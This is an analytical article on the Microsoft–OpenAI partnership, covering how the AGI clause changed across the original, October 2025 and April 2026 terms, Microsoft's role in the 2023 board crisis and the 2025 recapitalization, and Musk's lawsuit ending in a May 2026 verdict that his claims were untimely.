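The table shows what would happen to Microsoft's rights under each set of terms if OpenAI declared AGI in 2028 and started selling the new system. The first column assumes that OpenAI's declaration stands and that the old contract works as OpenAI publicly described it.

| Microsoft's rights | Original terms | October agreement, panel agrees | October agreement, panel refuses | April 2026 amendment |
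| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models from before AGI | Keeps to 2030 | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 |
| The AGI system and later models | Loses | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 | Keeps through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Keeps for older models | Loses | Keeps | Already gone |
| Research IP | Keeps for older technology | Loses in 2028 | Keeps through 2030 | Not announced |
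| Revenue share | Loses on AGI revenue | Loses | Keeps | Keeps through 2030, up to the cap |

Microsoft's biggest gain came in October 2025, when it secured rights to an AGI system whether or not the panel agreed that it was AGI. From then on, the panel's decision would have mainly affected Microsoft's income, its competitors' access to OpenAI's technology, and its own access to OpenAI's research. After April 2026, a declaration of AGI would change even less, and perhaps nothing.

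The compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work apply "prior to AGI being declared", whereas the research rights and the revenue share last until the panel verifies AGI. Read literally, these terms would free Microsoft from the thresholds once OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel rejected the declaration. The full contract may well address this. If it does not, OpenAI would have had a reason to be careful about declaring AGI too early.

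### Whether the nonprofit lost a safeguard

The obvious objection to these changes is that the nonprofit gave up a way to keep AGI out of commercial hands. Willison quotes a 2023 thought experiment by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, its board pays the investors their capped returns and says "bye", and OpenAI goes back to working for humanity. Musk testified that the founders had discussed something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported him as saying that any for-profit arm would have a profit limit and would cease to exist once somebody had "figured out" AGI. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he was not a neutral witness, but the original clause did let the board withhold AGI from OpenAI's largest investor.

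But the clause was narrower than Levine's story suggests. According to OpenAI, the clause kept AGI from Microsoft but did not stop OpenAI's own for-profit arm from selling AGI. The capped returns in Levine's story came from a separate term.

Defenders of the change can also argue that the clause was too vague to rely on. The Decoder noted that in August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". If the board had invoked the clause, it would probably have faced a lawsuit over that term from Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. If the profit test applied, the board could not have acted until OpenAI's systems were able to make about $100 billion in profit, and by then Microsoft would have held models nearly as good. The uncertainty was bad for both companies. Bloomberg reported that many on Wall Street saw the changing relationship as a serious uncertainty for Microsoft,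 whose shares rose as much as 4.2% on the day of the October announcement.

All this is a good reason to clarify the clause, but a poor reason to give Microsoft the AGI models. The companies could have kept the exclusion and let an independent panel decide when it applied. In October they created a panel but gave it no say over whether Microsoft would receive AGI. Microsoft's bargaining power explains that choice better than the clause's vagueness does. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization, and Microsoft wanted secure access to future models.

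How much the nonprofit lost depends on whether its board would have used the clause. The board might never have dared to, given how much OpenAI relied on Microsoft, but even an unused threat had some value in negotiations. The April 2026 amendment did not restore what the nonprofit had lost. It let OpenAI offer the same technology to other companies, which weakens Microsoft's hold on AGI but makes it more likely that several commercial companies will have it. It also removed OpenAI's main financial reason for declaring AGI, so outsiders will have one less reason to doubt such a declaration if OpenAI makes one.

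## Whether Microsoft's influence hurt the nonprofit

Critics and defenders of the recapitalization largely agree about what Microsoft received but disagree about who was responsible for what the nonprofit lost. Musk blamed both Microsoft and OpenAI's leaders. He argued in his lawsuit that Microsoft protected its interests in OpenAI in ways that harmed the nonprofit's mission, and his lawyers said that a series of deals with Microsoft had stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). On this view, Microsoft's veto over the recapitalization completed a takeover that had begun with its first investment. The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk also owned a competing for-profit AI company, xAI.

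Microsoft's executives say the company acted as an investor enforcing its contracts. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that it negotiated the best deal it could get, Piedmont Exedra reported. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board and could have lost its money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

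Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, thinks the nonprofit had long been a rubber stamp for the company it was supposed to control. If so, Microsoft could hardly have taken control from it, and most of the blame belongs to OpenAI's board and the attorneys general who let the recapitalization proceed, because they, unlike Microsoft, had a legal duty to protect the charity. Microsoft could still be liable for knowingly helping someone breach that duty.

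### Commercial pressure before 2023

Microsoft influenced OpenAI's business long before OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. In February 2021, during negotiations over Microsoft's second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, OpenAI's most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. She testified that Altman told her the company had to reach this target to keep receiving Microsoft's investments, and OpenAI expanded its sales staff in response. GeekWire found these exchanges in the court filings, along with January 2023 texts in which Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said sooner was best.

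Large investors often behave this way, and Altman seems to have been at least as eager as Microsoft. The evidence about the revenue target is also secondhand, since Murati was repeating what Altman said Microsoft wanted. An executive who wants his staff to sell more has a reason to say the investors insist on it.

The nonprofit's board was a weak counterweight. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". This fits Public Citizen's description of the board as a rubber stamp well, but a year after the release the same board dismissed the chief executive.

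### The November 2023 crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board voted 4–0 to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board relied partly on a report by Sutskever, one of the four, that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. It chose Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

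By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested OpenAI equity and almost twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. On Sunday night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees. Hundreds of them said they would go. On Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever testified that he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

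Microsoft did not start the revolt. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too. But Microsoft's offer made that threat much more credible, because employees could quit without giving up their equity. The board had little hope of waiting out a walkout that Microsoft was paying for, though it might have done so if leaving had cost employees a fortune.

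Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. This is believable, and most companies in Microsoft's position would have wanted to protect their investment. But whatever Microsoft's motive, the nonprofit could not use its legal right to dismiss its chief executive without risking the loss of nearly everyone who worked for him.

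Microsoft's executives also helped Altman choose the people who would oversee him. On November 21 he discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The court released most of the names in May 2026, and GeekWire published them. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out that Gordon had been a director of Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

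GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", which is only partly right. Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, although there may have been other reasons. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Summers still joined the board. Microsoft's executives suggested or praised eleven people in the thread (not counting Gordon, or Scott's joking offer to serve), and of those eleven, only Desmond-Hellmann was on the board by May 2026.

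Nadella also testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. That is a fair defense of Microsoft, but it makes OpenAI look worse. While negotiating his own reinstatement, Altman asked a commercial partner whether it could "live with" the directors of a charity that was supposed to put its mission before that partner's returns. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

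The day after the texts, Meyer published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (2023). Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in July 2024 as regulators scrutinized the partnership more closely, according to Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024).

The crisis is the best evidence for Musk's view and some evidence against Public Citizen's. The nonprofit's directors acted independently on the most important decision they could make, and Microsoft's money helped defeat them. Afterward, the directors who had learned of ChatGPT from social media were gone, and the new board had good reason to avoid another fight with Altman.

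### Who obtained what in 2025

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California did more than Microsoft to decide how much formal control the nonprofit kept. They obtained a commitment that the Foundation alone would appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. On questions of safety, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous, even if Microsoft and every other shareholder objects.

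These terms are hard to reconcile with the claim that the recapitalization gave Microsoft control. Microsoft's 27% of the shares did not entitle it to choose any directors. OpenAI proposed the version of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, and no public evidence shows that Microsoft insisted on it.

Still, the nonprofit had the formal power to replace OpenAI's leaders in 2023, and using it achieved little. The conditions do not stop a wealthy investor from offering jobs to the whole staff if the Foundation dismisses a chief executive again. They also depend on directors who are willing to use them. According to GeekWire, the Foundation's board had eight members in May 2026, including Altman, who runs the company that the board oversees.

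Microsoft's consent mattered more for money and technology than for control. In exchange for it, Microsoft got uncapped shares and rights to models developed after AGI. The three conditions on control did not affect these terms. But the attorneys general could have objected to the whole transaction if they believed the charity was getting too little, and neither did. They share responsibility for the price with the nonprofit's directors, who agreed to it.

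No public source shows Microsoft bargaining over the nonprofit's share. The filings that GeekWire reviewed cover the two sides' valuations of OpenAI and the size of Microsoft's stake. The January 2026 order on FindLaw does not mention bargaining over the nonprofit's share. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, so if they had found a message in which Microsoft tried to reduce that share, they would probably have included it. However, the record is incomplete, and such a message may exist elsewhere.

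Microsoft could affect the nonprofit's percentage without discussing it, because the shares had to add up to 100%. Its demands determined how much was left for the other owners, and OpenAI's side decided how much of that went to the nonprofit. If Microsoft had settled for 20% of the company instead of 27%, and the other owners had divided the remaining 7 points in proportion to their holdings, the nonprofit would have received about 2.5 points more, worth $12.5 billion at a company value of $500 billion. If it had received all 7 points, it would have gained $35 billion.

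Defense lawyers repeatedly told the jury that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion. That is a good answer to the charge that the deals left the charity with nothing. It does not show that the charity got a fair price, because even a stake that large could be worth less than what the charity gave up.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk's lawsuit was the only one of these disputes to put Microsoft's conduct before a jury. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. Under California law, a defendant is liable for this only if it knows that another person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. According to the order, the defendant must have actual knowledge of the specific wrong, not just a "hunch that something fishy was going on," but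 a plaintiff can prove that knowledge with circumstantial evidence.

Microsoft also could have assisted a breach only if OpenAI's leaders had committed one. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, on the condition, he said, that it remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. If so, the gifts may have created a charitable trust that OpenAI's leaders had to respect. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create such a trust.

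Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide Musk's claim in its favor without a trial, and disputed only that it had known of any breach. When ruling on such a request, a judge must read the evidence in the way that most favors the other side and ask whether a jury could reasonably disagree about the facts. In January 2026 she found that Musk had "considerable evidence" of Microsoft's knowledge and let the claim proceed.

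Part of that evidence was an email Scott wrote in March 2018, after Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". He had seen the problem 16 months before Microsoft's first investment. But he was guessing at the donors' beliefs and did not mention any legal duty. The venture Altman had described was also different from the one Microsoft later invested in, because it was to sell hardware and services for training AI.

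The judge also cited notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives, held a month after Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". According to the notes, the executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The last phrase has no object, and the judge presumed they meant OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". The notes show that Microsoft took Musk's complaint seriously, but the executives could just as easily have been worried about publicity as about a breach of trust.

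The plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 is stronger evidence. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a risk because the law limits how far charities can serve private interests. Microsoft knew that OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and why, 11 months before it agreed to invest another $10 billion. But the plan was OpenAI's, so it is much better evidence that Microsoft knew what was happening than that Microsoft was behind it.

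Microsoft answered that no witness had testified that anyone had told it about duties to Musk. OpenAI had not mentioned any agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status. It had also stated in each of its main agreements with Microsoft that the deal would not violate its obligations to anyone else. The judge replied that this contradicted Musk's account but did not negate his evidence. She was probably right to leave the question to a trial. Musk would still have struggled there, because none of the documents she cited shows anyone at Microsoft acknowledging the conditions he said he had attached to his gifts.

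The same order ended two of Musk's other claims against Microsoft. One, for interfering with a contract, depended on a contract claim against OpenAI that Musk had abandoned. The other, for unjust enrichment, failed as a separate claim because Musk had no evidence that Microsoft had obtained anything directly from him.

### Nadella's testimony

Nadella testified on May 11, 2026, that the decision to invest was a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In response to questions from Microsoft's lawyer, he said that Musk had not contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model or the 2023 investment, although the two had each other's phone numbers, GeekWire reported. This helps Microsoft less than it sounds, because Musk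 had objected to the GPT-3 license in public, and the October 2020 notes show that Nadella knew about his concerns.

Nadella also said the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", but he acknowledged under cross-examination that he did not know of any full-time employees there before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. The Foundation did make grants in 2025, but the fact that he did not know of them suggests that the nonprofit's work beyond owning and overseeing OpenAI was too small for its biggest partner to notice.

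### The verdict and the appeal

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and one against Microsoft, for aiding and abetting the breach. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against the OpenAI defendants too late.

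The time limit was three years, and Musk had sued in August 2024. He said he had not realized what was happening until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. His complaint on Twitter helped him show that Microsoft knew of his concerns in 2020, but it also made his account harder to believe, because it suggested he had known enough to sue much earlier.

The jurors never considered Microsoft's conduct. The Decoder (2026) reported that they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. SFist (2026), relaying NBC News, wrote that they had rejected the claim against Microsoft on the same grounds, but Law360 reported that they did not need to reach it. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed all the claims. Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable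 trust. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a trust, or whether Microsoft had known about a breach or helped with it.

Microsoft welcomed the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely", which accurately describes the ruling. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He is right that the court did not decide the merits, so the alleged theft remains unproven.

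Musk had asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The dismissal left the recapitalization and the attorneys general's conditions in place. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, which would not by itself stop either attorney general from reopening the matter.

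Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Eight days after the verdict, his lawyers were still working on the appeal and preparing for a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

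That phase could bring Microsoft's conduct back before the court because it covers whether Microsoft and OpenAI broke antitrust law. On July 1, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and all other claims that don't yet have a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). In federal court, the losing side usually can't appeal until the whole case has a final judgment, so the unresolved antitrust claims may delay Musk's challenge to the verdict.
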